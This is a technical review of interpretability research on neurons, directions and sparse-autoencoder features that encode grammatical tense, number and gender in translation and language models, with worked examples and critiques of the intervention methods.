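In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues call an encoding functional if the network relies on it and spurious if it doesn't. They note that a property must be extractable for the network to use it, but that being extractable doesn't mean it is used. Probing can therefore narrow the search for tense neurons, but identifying the ones the network uses requires changing activations and observing the output.

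### Shifting neurons in multilingual BERT

Bau's team had intervened on neurons in a recurrent translator, where their best settings changed tense in up to 67% of cases, number in 37% and gender in 21%. In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov used interventions to compare the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings of neurons in multilingual BERT. They changed the top k neurons from each ranking in layer 2, 7 or 12 and let the remaining layers compute the output. They did this in English, Spanish and French, for every word in a sentence with the grammatical property.

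The model could see all the words, so without intervention it should simply output each word it had received. Any other word counts as an error. The researchers wanted a particular kind of error, in which the word keeps its lemma (its dictionary form) but changes its grammatical value. They call this "correct lemma, wrong value", and measure it as a share of all predictions. For a change of tense in "makes", the possible outcomes include these:

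| Output | Error | Correct lemma, wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| makes | no | no |
| made | yes | yes |
| make | yes | no |
| prepared | yes | no |

In *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, a workshop version of the study, Antverg and Belinkov give two examples of tense changes, "using" to "used" and "think" to "thought".

To shift a word from label z to label z′, they changed the activation hⱼ of each selected neuron j to

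h′ⱼ = hⱼ + αⱼ (qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z))

where qⱼ(z) is the neuron's mean activation for label z in the training data. The coefficient αⱼ falls on a logarithmic scale from β for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. Suppose a neuron has a mean of −0.2 on masculine words and 0.1 on feminine ones, and an activation of −0.15 on a particular masculine word. With a coefficient of 1, the new activation is 0.15. With a coefficient of 8, it is 2.25.

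These shifts preserve differences between words with the same label, unlike the fixed values that Bau's team used. The researchers tried values of β from 1 to 12 and chose 8. Raising β produced more of the desired changes but also more errors.

Shifting the 50 neurons ranked highest by Probeless for Spanish gender in layer 2 caused errors in 49% of predictions. About three quarters of these errors (37% of all predictions) were the intended change, with the correct lemma but the wrong gender. Setting the same neurons to zero produced none of the intended changes and caused errors in only 1% of predictions.

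### Which ranking finds the neurons that matter

The success rate rises as more neurons are shifted, then levels off. The table gives the rate at this plateau, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets.

| Property | Layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
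| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless does best for Spanish gender in all three layers and for Spanish number in layers 2 and 12. The linear ranking does best for English tense in every layer and is one point ahead for Spanish number in layer 7. But Probeless usually needs the fewest neurons. For English tense, it comes close to the linear ranking with 30 neurons instead of 50 or 60.

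Probeless has the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 cases that Antverg and Belinkov tested across properties and layers in multilingual BERT. In XLM-R, the linear ranking does about as well as Probeless. English tense is a consistent exception, because the linear ranking also comes first in all three tested layers of XLM-R and of an English-only BERT.

The Gaussian ranking was the best at choosing small groups of neurons for a classifier, but it does worst overall here, perhaps partly because it skips duplicates. The researchers conclude that the information a network encodes and the information it uses overlap but aren't the same.

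But the comparison favours Probeless for a reason unrelated to whether the network uses the neurons. The formula moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. With a coefficient of 8, a neuron whose means differ by 0.6 moves by 4.8, while one whose means differ by 0.2 moves by 1.6. Probeless therefore tends to change the vector more, which may also help explain its higher error rate. A fairer comparison would change the vector by the same total amount for every ranking.

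The results also differ from those of the recurrent translator, where gender was the hardest property to change. With Probeless, the success rates for Spanish tense were 27%, 20% and 33% in layers 2, 7 and 12, and the rates for gender were higher in all three layers. One likely reason is that the researchers shifted all the words with gender in a sentence, so a feminine article no longer contradicted a noun they were trying to make masculine. Articles and many adjectives also have masculine and feminine forms under one lemma, unlike most nouns. English number was much harder to change, with rates of 6%, 11% and 17%.

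### Why setting neurons to zero can fail

In most of the BERT experiments, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words such as "and" and "if". Once they had zeroed 600 to 700 neurons, it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the bottom-ranked neurons gave better results than zeroing the top-ranked ones.

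Redundancy can explain why so many neurons seem dispensable. If the remaining neurons still identify a word and its gender, the later layers can reproduce the word. Removing neurons may harm a translation model more, since translation requires more information from a vector than the identity of a visible word. In the recurrent networks of Bau's team, zeroing 50 of 500 neurons lowered BLEU scores by up to 20 points.

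Zero may also be the wrong value to represent missing information. Suppose a neuron's mean is −0.6 on singular nouns and −0.2 on plural ones. Setting it to zero on a singular noun moves it past the plural mean, which adds evidence for the plural. If a neuron normally stays far from zero, the change can also disrupt later layers. Replacing the activation with the neuron's average over all words would avoid these problems, but not the problem of redundancy.

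Finally, the success measure is poorly suited to zeroing. Removing evidence that a word is masculine doesn't supply evidence that it is feminine, so there is little reason to expect the feminine form. The 1% error rate is more informative than the 0% success rate because it shows that the model could do without the 50 neurons, although it may still have used them when they were present.

### Why a successful shift doesn't prove normal use

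Shifting a neuron's value can make it determine the decoder's prediction, even if its weight is small. Suppose the simple decoder gives neuron 1 a weight of 3 and neuron 2 a weight of 0.25, and an experimenter changes only neuron 2's value for the word "supported".

| Change to neuron 2 | New activation | Probability of "apoyó" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 93% |
| set to zero | 0 | 92% |
| shifted with a coefficient of 1 | −0.8 | 90% |
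| shifted with a coefficient of 8 | −12 | 35% |

Normally, neuron 2 supplies only about 8% of the score. Moving it to its present-tense value hardly changes the decoder's choice. The larger shift reverses the choice because it multiplies a small weight by an activation that no real verb produces. This reversal shows that neuron 2 can affect the output, but it greatly exaggerates the neuron's usual role.

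The BERT experiments applied the coefficient of 8 only to the top-ranked neuron and shifted the others less, but many of the shifts probably still went well beyond the mean of the desired label. Low values of β produced few of the desired changes, so shifts of a more natural size were apparently too weak, either because other neurons carried the same signal or because the selected neurons normally have only modest influence.

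In the study's controls, shifting random neurons raised the error rate only occasionally and slightly, and shifting the bottom-ranked neurons had no effect. This is evidence against general disruption as the explanation. For Probeless, however, the control with bottom-ranked neurons provides almost no evidence, because these neurons have nearly equal means for the two labels and the formula barely moves them. A better control would move random neurons by the same distance as the top-ranked ones.

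It would also help to keep shifts within the range of activations that occur on real words and to measure the output as the shift increases. If moving a neuron from its usual past-tense value to its usual present-tense value changes the verb, the evidence that the network normally uses that neuron for tense is much stronger than if the change requires a shift eight times as large.

### Number units in a recurrent language model

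Zeroing neurons can work well when the task is chosen carefully. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues studied an English model with two layers of 650 neurons, which they call units, in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). They gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The boy near the cars", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet". To succeed, the model has to retain the number of "boy" despite the plural "cars".

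"Finding the Neurons That Encode Tense, Number and Gender in Neural Machine Translation" set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test. Units 776 and 988 stood out. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

| Sentence | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
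| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

Removing unit 776 harms only sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 harms only those with singular subjects. When the two nouns differ in number, accuracy falls to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. General damage to the model wouldn't produce such a selective pattern.

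The researchers also explained how the units work. An LSTM unit has a memory cell, whose value C at word t is

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜC̃ₜ

Here C̃ₜ is a candidate value based on the current input and the previous state. The forget gate fₜ determines how much of the old value to keep, and the input gate iₜ determines how much of the candidate to add. If "boy" sets the cell of unit 988 to −1, a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 will keep it there while the model processes "near the cars". The measured gates largely follow this pattern. The outgoing weights are also consistent with this account, because they separate singular verb forms from plural ones.

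Zero seems a fairly natural value for these units, since each becomes strongly active for only one grammatical number. This may be one reason the method worked here and not in BERT.

Units other than 776 and 988 also encode number. A linear probe trained on the other 1,298 could read the subject's number for several words, but its predictions reversed at a second noun with a different number. Ten of these units encode the number of the most recent noun. In simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", zeroing either 776 or 988 had little effect, but zeroing the ten together reduced accuracy more than zeroing random groups of the same size. Whether the model depends on a given number unit therefore varies with the sentence, and a probe that reads number only at the subject would not show the difference.

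The choice of test sentences also matters. On natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Average accuracy on ordinary text would therefore not have revealed that the singular unit is essential in harder sentences.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 Italian LSTM language models. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing fewer than four units reduced every model to chance. They also tested gender with sentences like "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" (the boy next to the woman is short), where the adjective must be masculine. With three units removed, the average scores were 0.56 for masculine subjects and 0.52 for feminine ones, where chance is 0.5.

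So a recurrent network can depend on a few neurons for gender as well as number, but these results may not carry over to translation encoders. A recurrent language model has to carry the subject's number through every intervening word to the verb. Attention lets a translation decoder go back to the noun's vector, so a translation model has less need of a neuron that stores number over a distance. The Italian models also receive words that already show gender, unlike an English-Spanish encoder.

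Lasri and colleagues used the same kind of agreement task on BERT, but removed information from the whole vector. They trained a linear probe to read number, removed the combination of neurons it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could find number. BERT then chose the wrong verb form more often, so it uses the linear encoding of number.

The experiment also showed that BERT relies on separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs. Probing had missed this because a probe trained on both together read number almost perfectly. BERT passes number from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words. A probe can still read number from the noun in later layers, where the choice of verb form presumably no longer depends on it. This is a realistic case of leftover information, although BERT may still need it for predictions about the noun itself.

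### When the probe is right and the translation is wrong

Speech translation lets us compare what a probe can read with what a translator does. If an English speaker says "I was born", the French translation needs "né" for a man or "née" for a woman, and the voice may be the only clue. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, published in 2025, tested three models on translation into Spanish, French and Italian. One is a Transformer encoder-decoder trained for speech translation. The others, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, connect a pretrained speech encoder to a text translation system through an adapter, which converts the speech vectors into a form the text system can use.

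The researchers trained probes to predict whether speakers had declared their pronouns as "he" or "she". The table gives averages over the three languages. The probe scores are F1 averaged over the two genders, and for the two models with an adapter, they were measured after it. Translation accuracy covers only cases where the model produced the expected word in either gender.

| Model | Probe F1 | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
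|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% |
| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% |
| SeamlessM4T | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% |

ZeroSwot's probe score before the adapter was 89.6. A researcher who probed only the speech encoder would have concluded that the speaker's gender was available for translation, but most of this information never reaches the text system. The speech encoder is thus like the neuron without an outgoing weight, except that the adapter passes on a little of the information.

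Probe scores and translation accuracy were almost perfectly correlated across the models and languages (R² = 0.99). This is consistent with the models using the speaker's voice, but the correlation rests on nine data points from only three models, which also differ in design and training. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation.

Even in the encoder-decoder, the gender in the translation sometimes differed from the gender the probe read. The probe correctly identified a woman but the model used a masculine form in 33 cases in Spanish, 33 in French and 38 in Italian. The opposite error, a feminine form for a man the probe had correctly identified, occurred only 4, 4 and 2 times. The researchers attribute many of the errors to occupational stereotypes and others to difficult agreement. For example, "bridge builder", referring to a woman, became "un constructor de puente"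 in Spanish, and "goalkeeper" became "un gardien" in French.

In one Italian translation, a woman who described herself as a researcher and a professor was called "ricercatrice", which is feminine, and "professore", which is masculine, in the same sentence. The decoder evidently had some information about her gender when it chose the first noun, so the masculine "professore" is weak evidence that the decoder ignores the voice. A stronger association between professors and men may have outweighed that information. Similarly, other evidence that contributes −3 to a decoder's score will outweigh a tense neuron that contributes 2.4, even though the decoder uses both.

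Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, examined this conflict in the same encoder-decoder and in models with a different kind of encoder. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros to measure the decoder's gender bias without audio. The decoder strongly favored masculine forms, but with the audio restored, the models could override this bias. An all-zero input is as artificial for a decoder as a zeroed neuron is for BERT, so the exact strength of the bias is uncertain.

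Word frequencies can't explain the feminine translations either. In Spanish, 173 of the encoder-decoder's 197 feminine forms were of words that appeared more often in the masculine in its training data. Conti and colleagues then masked the parts of the audio that most affected the choice of gender. Masking 1% to 20% of these parts reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of examples, depending on the model and language. This is direct evidence that the translations depend on the audio, which a probe alone can't provide. But it doesn't identify the neurons that carry the information to the decoder.

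## Single neurons, directions and learned features in Transformers

The translation models in which Bau's team changed tense, number or gender by resetting neurons were all recurrent networks, so the findings may not carry over to Transformers, where individual neurons play a different role. More generally, a network can store tense along a direction, a fixed mixture of many neurons, and then no single neuron is the right part to look for.

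### Rotating two neurons

Suppose an encoder's vector for a verb has only two neurons. Neuron 1 is 1 for the past and −1 for the present, and neuron 2 is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces the activations z₁ and z₂ with

u = (z₁ − z₂) / √2 and v = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

The table shows the vectors that lead to four Spanish forms of "support".

| Spanish form | z₁ (tense) | z₂ (number) | u | v |
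|---|---|---|---|---|
| apoyó (past, singular) | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| apoyaron (past, plural) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| apoya (present, singular) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| apoyan (present, plural) | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The next layer can compensate by changing its weights. If it used the score 3z₁ to choose the past tense, it can now use 2.12u + 2.12v, which is still 3 for both past forms and −3 for both present forms. The rotated network then translates every sentence exactly as the original did.

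A linear probe can also do as well as before. If its weights were 2 and 0, the new weights are 1.41 and 1.41. Their squares still add up to 4, so the L2 penalty is the same for both networks. The L1 penalty rises from 2 to 2.83, so LCA, which uses both penalties, slightly favours the original axes.

The scores of single neurons change much more. Originally, a researcher could read the tense of every verb from neuron 1. After the rotation, using either neuron alone gives the right tense for 75% of verbs, because the neuron is zero for half of them and the researcher has to guess the tense of those. The differences of means change from 2 and 0 to 1.41 for both neurons. Erasing u would remove the tense of "apoyó" and "apoyan" but not of "apoyaron" and "apoya". A researcher would conclude that tense is distributed in one network and localised in the other, although the two networks behave identically.

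In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) make the same argument with a three-number vector that encodes "noun", "singular" and "animal". They use it to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. In their examples from an image classifier, one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. In the table, u and v are mildly polysemantic, since each responds to both tense and number.

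Polysemantic neurons make interventions riskier. Moving u from 1.41 to −1.41 turns "apoyó" into "apoyan", which changes both tense and number. Something similar may have happened when Bau's team modified a number neuron for "parties" and the noun itself changed.

### Where single units matter

The rotation leaves the network's behaviour unchanged only if the next step mixes neurons freely. Some steps treat each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a role that arbitrary mixtures of neurons don't have.

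Each memory cell in an LSTM has its own forget gate, which multiplies the cell's value by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose cell 1 holds 0.8 for tense and cell 2 holds 0.6 for some detail of the current word. Gates of 1 and 0 keep the tense and delete the detail, leaving 0.8 and 0. If a 45-degree rotation mixes the two, the cells hold 0.14 and 0.99, and keeping only the tense would mean changing both values to 0.57. The first gate would have to multiply its cell by 4, which is outside its range. Separate cells therefore make it easier for an LSTM to keep some information longer than the rest.

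The results from recurrent translators fit this, though it doesn't guarantee one cell per grammatical feature. If the choice of axes were arbitrary, we wouldn't expect the tense neuron of one network to closely match single neurons in so many others. The two number units in the English language model that Lakretz's team studied also fit, since that model had to keep the subject's number while it processed other nouns.

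Transformers have a comparable step inside their feed-forward blocks. For a vector h, *Neuron Specialization* (2024) gives the computation, without constant terms, as

FFN(h) = ReLU(h W₁) W₂

The matrix W₁ produces a longer list of intermediate values, ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector of the original length. ReLU acts on each intermediate value separately, so it turns 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 again. So changing W₂ cannot generally undo a rotation applied before ReLU. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that such functions make meaning somewhat more likely to concentrate in single neurons, but don't eliminate polysemantic ones.

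*Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models* (2023) describes these intermediate neurons as detectors, each triggered by specific patterns in the input. According to *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), earlier work found many feed-forward neurons that are mostly inactive and others that respond only to particular words or short phrases. A neuron that responds only to "las" would be a poor candidate for a gender neuron, even though its activity would predict feminine gender and plural number.

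Single positions in the vector that passes from one Transformer layer to the next have some special role, but a smaller one than LSTM cells or feed-forward neurons have. In the design that Solinsky and Pakhomov describe, each layer reads this vector through matrices and adds its own output to it. If we rotate the vector and everything the layers add to it, new matrices can compensate almost completely. They can't compensate fully because normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's values and multiplies each position by its own factor.

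Much of the evidence on neuron rankings comes from studies of BERT and multilingual BERT, which mostly ranked positions in the vectors that layers output. Top-ranked neurons in these studies usually do better than random ones, but that would happen even if the axes were arbitrary. If tense lay along a random direction among 768 neurons, the 50 neurons with the largest components would still account for about a third of its squared length, while 50 random neurons would account for about 6.5%. A better test would rotate the stored vectors at random, rank the new axes and compare the results. If the top 50 new axes predicted tense as well as the top 50 neurons, there would be little reason to study the original neurons.

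### The same neurons in several languages

If a multilingual model used the same neurons for grammatical number in every language, those neurons would be useful targets for correcting translations. Using the Probeless ranking, Antverg and Belinkov found that Spanish and French share 70 of the top 100 neurons for number in a middle layer of multilingual BERT, against 13 expected by chance. Other rankings were less consistent across languages, and the Gaussian ranking rarely showed any consistency.

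In XLM-R, the overlap was at least as large as expected by chance for every pair of configurations, and usually larger. The researchers suggest that some of the model's neurons encode several grammatical attributes, which would make them polysemantic. However, Probeless's bias towards large activations could also produce this overlap.

If number lies along the same direction in Spanish and French, the same neurons will have large shares of it in both languages, even if the axes are arbitrary. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the two languages share a representation of number, but weak evidence that the representation consists of individual neurons.

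Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, measured neuron overlap across 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. They used the final layers of multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. For each category and language, they trained a latent-variable probe, which uses one set of weights for any group of neurons, and greedily selected 50 neurons. To prevent memorisation, they split the words so that no dictionary form occurred in both the training and test data.

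On average, two languages shared about 10 of their top 50 neurons, or 20%. Two random sets of 50 from the 768 neurons would share about three. The team tested the overlap for each pair of languages for statistical significance and corrected for the large number of tests. The table shows the share of pairs with significant overlap.

| Feature | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
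|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |

Neurons that encode number are shared across languages much more widely than those that encode gender or tense. One reason may be that languages divide tense and gender differently. For most categories, overlap was lower when the category had more possible values, but number didn't follow this pattern. Languages of the same genus, such as the Baltic languages, shared more neurons than unrelated ones, and languages with more training data also showed more overlap.

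Stańczak and colleagues conclude that larger models share fewer neurons across languages, perhaps because a small model has to reuse what it learns. The results for gender and tense fit this conclusion, but for number, the percentage of language pairs with significant overlap rises from 51% to 74% in the larger XLM-R. The larger model has longer vectors, so less overlap is expected by chance, and the same number of shared neurons is stronger evidence of real overlap.

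Greedy selection may also undercount the neurons shared between languages. If two neurons carry the same information about tense, the search may select one for Spanish and the other for French, and neither would count as shared. This could explain part of the difference from the 70 shared Probeless neurons, though the studies also used different layers and different numbers of neurons.

Similar results exist for neurons that affect a model's output. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that languages share neurons that influence whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject, in models that predict text from left to right. Durrani and colleagues found that multilingual models distribute neurons for the same grammatical concepts similarly across layers in different languages. This is a weaker similarity, because two languages can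 use the same layer without using the same neurons.

*On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) searched XGLM-564M, a multilingual language model, for neurons specific to each of six languages. Any two languages shared fewer than 5% of these neurons. This does not rule out shared number neurons, because the search looked for neurons that distinguish one language from the others.

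### Neurons in Transformer translators

Several studies have examined neurons in Transformer translators, but only to find which language pairs they serve. *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) estimated each neuron's importance for different language pairs. For most neurons, the highest importance was twice the lowest. Many neurons were especially important for Romanian-to-Italian or English-to-Romanian translation, but few were for Italian-to-English. The study used these differences to assign neurons to language pairs, and its BLEU scores for the three directions were 0.67 to 1.7 points higher than those of an ordinary multilingual translator.

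*Neuron Specialization* found that neurons in the feed-forward layers of a multilingual translator also specialise by translation task, and proposes further training that uses this specialisation to improve translation. *One Model to Translate Them All?* examines how specialisation develops when researchers train copies of a model separately and then merge their weights. These studies don't show whether a neuron carries tense or gender, because a neuron that is important for translating into Italian might help with gender, word order or vocabulary.

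No published study appears to have isolated neurons for tense, number or gender in a Transformer translator. Research on gender in these systems has looked at other parts of the model. For example, *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) measured how strongly attention in the encoder of the English-Italian OPUS-MT system links a pronoun to a profession. It also cites evidence that encoder-decoder Transformers may integrate much of the context in the decoder. If that holds for gender, an encoder-only search like that of Bau and colleagues could miss many of the relevant neurons.

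Gender information can also be spread along the sequence. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* compared ways of combining a recording's vectors before predicting the speaker's gender. Averaging all the vectors gave a mean F1 of 76.2 across three models, while a probe that could weight some moments more than others reached 85.8. Ranking neurons by their average over a whole recording could therefore miss a signal that is strong only at certain moments.

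### Sparse autoencoders

If grammatical information lies along directions, researchers need a way to find them. SVCCA does this by comparing networks, and a difference of means does it with labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a small additional network that learns to describe each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained theirs mainly as follows:

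1. Collect many vectors h from the network under study.
2. Compute a much longer list of values, z = Wₑh + bₑ. Keep the k largest values and set the others to zero.
3. Rebuild the vector as ĥ = W_d z + b_d. Each column of W_d is a direction, and the corresponding value in z determines how much of it to include.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between h and ĥ.

Researchers call each direction a feature, and its value in z is the feature's activation. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) trained SAEs for Llama-3-8B and the multilingual model Aya-23-8B. The basic design it describes adds an L1 penalty on the activations instead of keeping a fixed number of them. This can harm reconstruction, because the SAE can lower the penalty by making activations too small, so the study used a modified design to reduce the problem.

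In the rotated two-neuron example, an SAE might learn the direction (0.71, 0.71) for past tense and (−0.71, 0.71) for plural number. The vector for "apoyaron", (0, 1.41), is the sum of these two directions, up to rounding. The SAE would thus recover the original tense and number signals from two polysemantic neurons.

However, the SAE could also learn one feature for "past and plural" with the direction (0, 1). Activating one feature instead of two lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the combined feature here. Real networks represent far too many combinations for each to have its own feature, but some combined features are likely. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that no clear mathematical test shows whether an SAE has found the network's own basic concepts. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) likewise treats it as a hypothesis that features come closer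 than neurons to having a single meaning, and suggests checking features on the inputs that activate them most.

Good reconstruction isn't enough to validate an SAE's features. The SAEs that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained on the language model Pythia-70M accounted for 80% to 90% of the variance in most parts of the model. SAEs trained on a version of Pythia with random weights accounted for about the same share, although that model had learned no grammar.

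### Plural features in English

Solinsky and Pakhomov used SAEs to study how three language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters (Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b) make English verbs agree with their subjects. They paired prompts that differ only in number, such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park", and measured whether the model gave higher probabilities to singular or plural verbs. They used 367 verb pairs because a feature that affects only "is" and "are" might have a function other than agreement.

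They first looked for features whose activations differ between singular and plural prompts. They then gave a feature in one prompt the activation it has in the other. The strength of the effect when making a plural prompt singular is

(B_changed − B_plural) / (B_singular − B_plural)

where B measures the preference for singular verbs. If B is 1.5 for the singular prompt and −1.0 for the plural one, and the change raises the latter to 0.25, the strength is 1.25/2.5, or 0.5. A strength of 1 means that the model treats the changed prompt like the singular one. The researchers used the corresponding formula for making a singular prompt plural.

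The table gives the results for one prominent plural feature in each model's word vectors. The same feature appears in all three sentence types.

| Model | Prompt and noun changed | Removing the plural | Adding the plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "men" in "The men in the park" | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | "men" in "The men that the dog sees" | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | "dogs" in "The man that the dogs" | 0.74 | 0.19 |
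| Gemma-2-2b | "men" in "The men in the park" | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "men" in "The men that the dog sees" | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "dogs" in "The man that the dogs" | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | "men" in "The men in the park" | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | "men" in "The men that the dog sees" | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | "dogs" in "The man that the dogs" | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Plural features changed agreement more effectively than singular ones. Only one of the word-vector features with a strong effect was more active on singular nouns, and it mattered for only one type of sentence in Llama. The researchers conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. In Pythia, the most important route to a plural verb suppresses a feature that otherwise favours singular verbs.

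The comparison between removing and adding a plural feature supports this only in part. Removing it has the larger effect in Pythia and Gemma, but adding it has the larger effect in Llama. The SAE may also create some of the asymmetry. Its constant term b_d can represent the usual case, and singular nouns are common, so the SAE can distinguish singular from plural with only a plural feature. A useful check would be to shift the model's vectors along the difference between the singular and plural means, in both directions and without an SAE.

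Some features on plural nouns had no effect on the verb. Like probes, features can reveal information that the model encodes but doesn't use, so interventions are still needed when features replace neurons. Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers added it to the last word of "The man that the dog sees". In normal sentences, though, it followed the number of "dog", not "man", so the intervention alone would have wrongly suggested that Pythia uses it to make the main verb agree with "man".

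The plural features in Pythia also respond most strongly to different kinds of nouns. One responds most to people and organisations, such as "women" and "companies", another to objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third to nouns connected with art, religion and communication. A researcher who tested only "children" might mistake the first for a general plural feature.

These features aren't independent units either. In prompts such as "The men in the park", the effects of removing each of Pythia's eight plural features separately have strengths that add up to 3.5, although a strength of 1 would be enough to make the prompt singular. The features' directions probably overlap, so removing one also removes part of others. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs sometimes split what should be one feature into several.

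In one part of the model, the features were no better than random directions. The researchers were looking for the features that make an attention mechanism copy grammatical number from a noun to the end of the prompt. They removed each of 1,024 features in turn from the vector that controls this copying. The effect of the plural signal fell by more than half in 11.04% of cases, compared with 11.62% when they removed random directions. Studies of single neurons would also benefit from a comparison with random directions.

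A Pythia feature that promotes English plural verbs also raises the probability of "são" ("are") in Portuguese, "sont" ("are") in French and "hanno" ("have") in Italian. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) cites the earlier study of Llama-3 and Aya for features that represent number, gender and tense in several languages. In translation, such features might allow the same intervention in several target languages, but these studies concern language models, not dedicated translation models.

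### German articles

Drechsel and colleagues examined whether language models represent German gender as a general rule or learn which article usually appears in which context. German articles depend on the noun's gender and on its case, which marks its role in the sentence. The same article can appear in unrelated combinations of gender and case.

| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
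|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article "der" is masculine for the subject of a sentence but feminine in the dative and genitive. If a model follows grammatical rules, changing "der" to "die" for masculine subjects shouldn't affect feminine nouns in the dative.

The team studied six models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. They used GRADIEND, a method that works with weights instead of activations. For a sentence with a hidden article, they calculated how the model's weights would need to change to make a different article more likely. A small network trained on many such changes learned to summarise each one as a single number and to turn that number back into a weight change. Its training also included examples of all other combinations of gender and case, for which the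 correct change was zero.

The changes still affect sentences they weren't trained for. In GermanBERT, the researchers trained one change to replace "der" with "die" for feminine nouns, turning the genitive into the accusative. It raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in those sentences and by 0.66 points where "der" belonged to a masculine subject, compared with 0.18 points in text chosen to contain few clues to gender or case. The model apparently connects the two uses of "der", although they differ in both gender and case.

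The weights also suggest memorisation. The team compared the 1,000 most affected weights for different changes between the same two articles. Averaged over the models, the largest overlap within each group was between 75% and 90%, compared with 38.9% for a control group of changes between different articles. Some overlap is expected even in a model that follows rules, since all the changes in a group have to make the same word more probable. The unwanted effects on other sentences are therefore better evidence of memorisation than the overlap.

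The researchers conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. This is reasonable, but most probabilities shifted by less than one percentage point, because they used only changes to the model that preserved at least 99% of its general performance. Llama also showed less spreading than the smaller models. In a manual check, the automatic labels for gender and case were right only 82% of the time.

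In a model that translates into German, a neuron that seems to encode masculine gender might really promote the word "der". Testing it only on subjects would hide this. A researcher could also test it on feminine nouns in the dative, which take "der" too, so a gender neuron and a "der" neuron should behave differently there.

### A direction for grammatical gender

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) looked for a direction that represents the gender of nouns for things, separate from the gender of people. Xiao and Li placed each of 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns, half masculine and half feminine, in ten simple sentence templates. They took vectors from the final layers of four Transformer encoders, including multilingual BERT and XLM-R.

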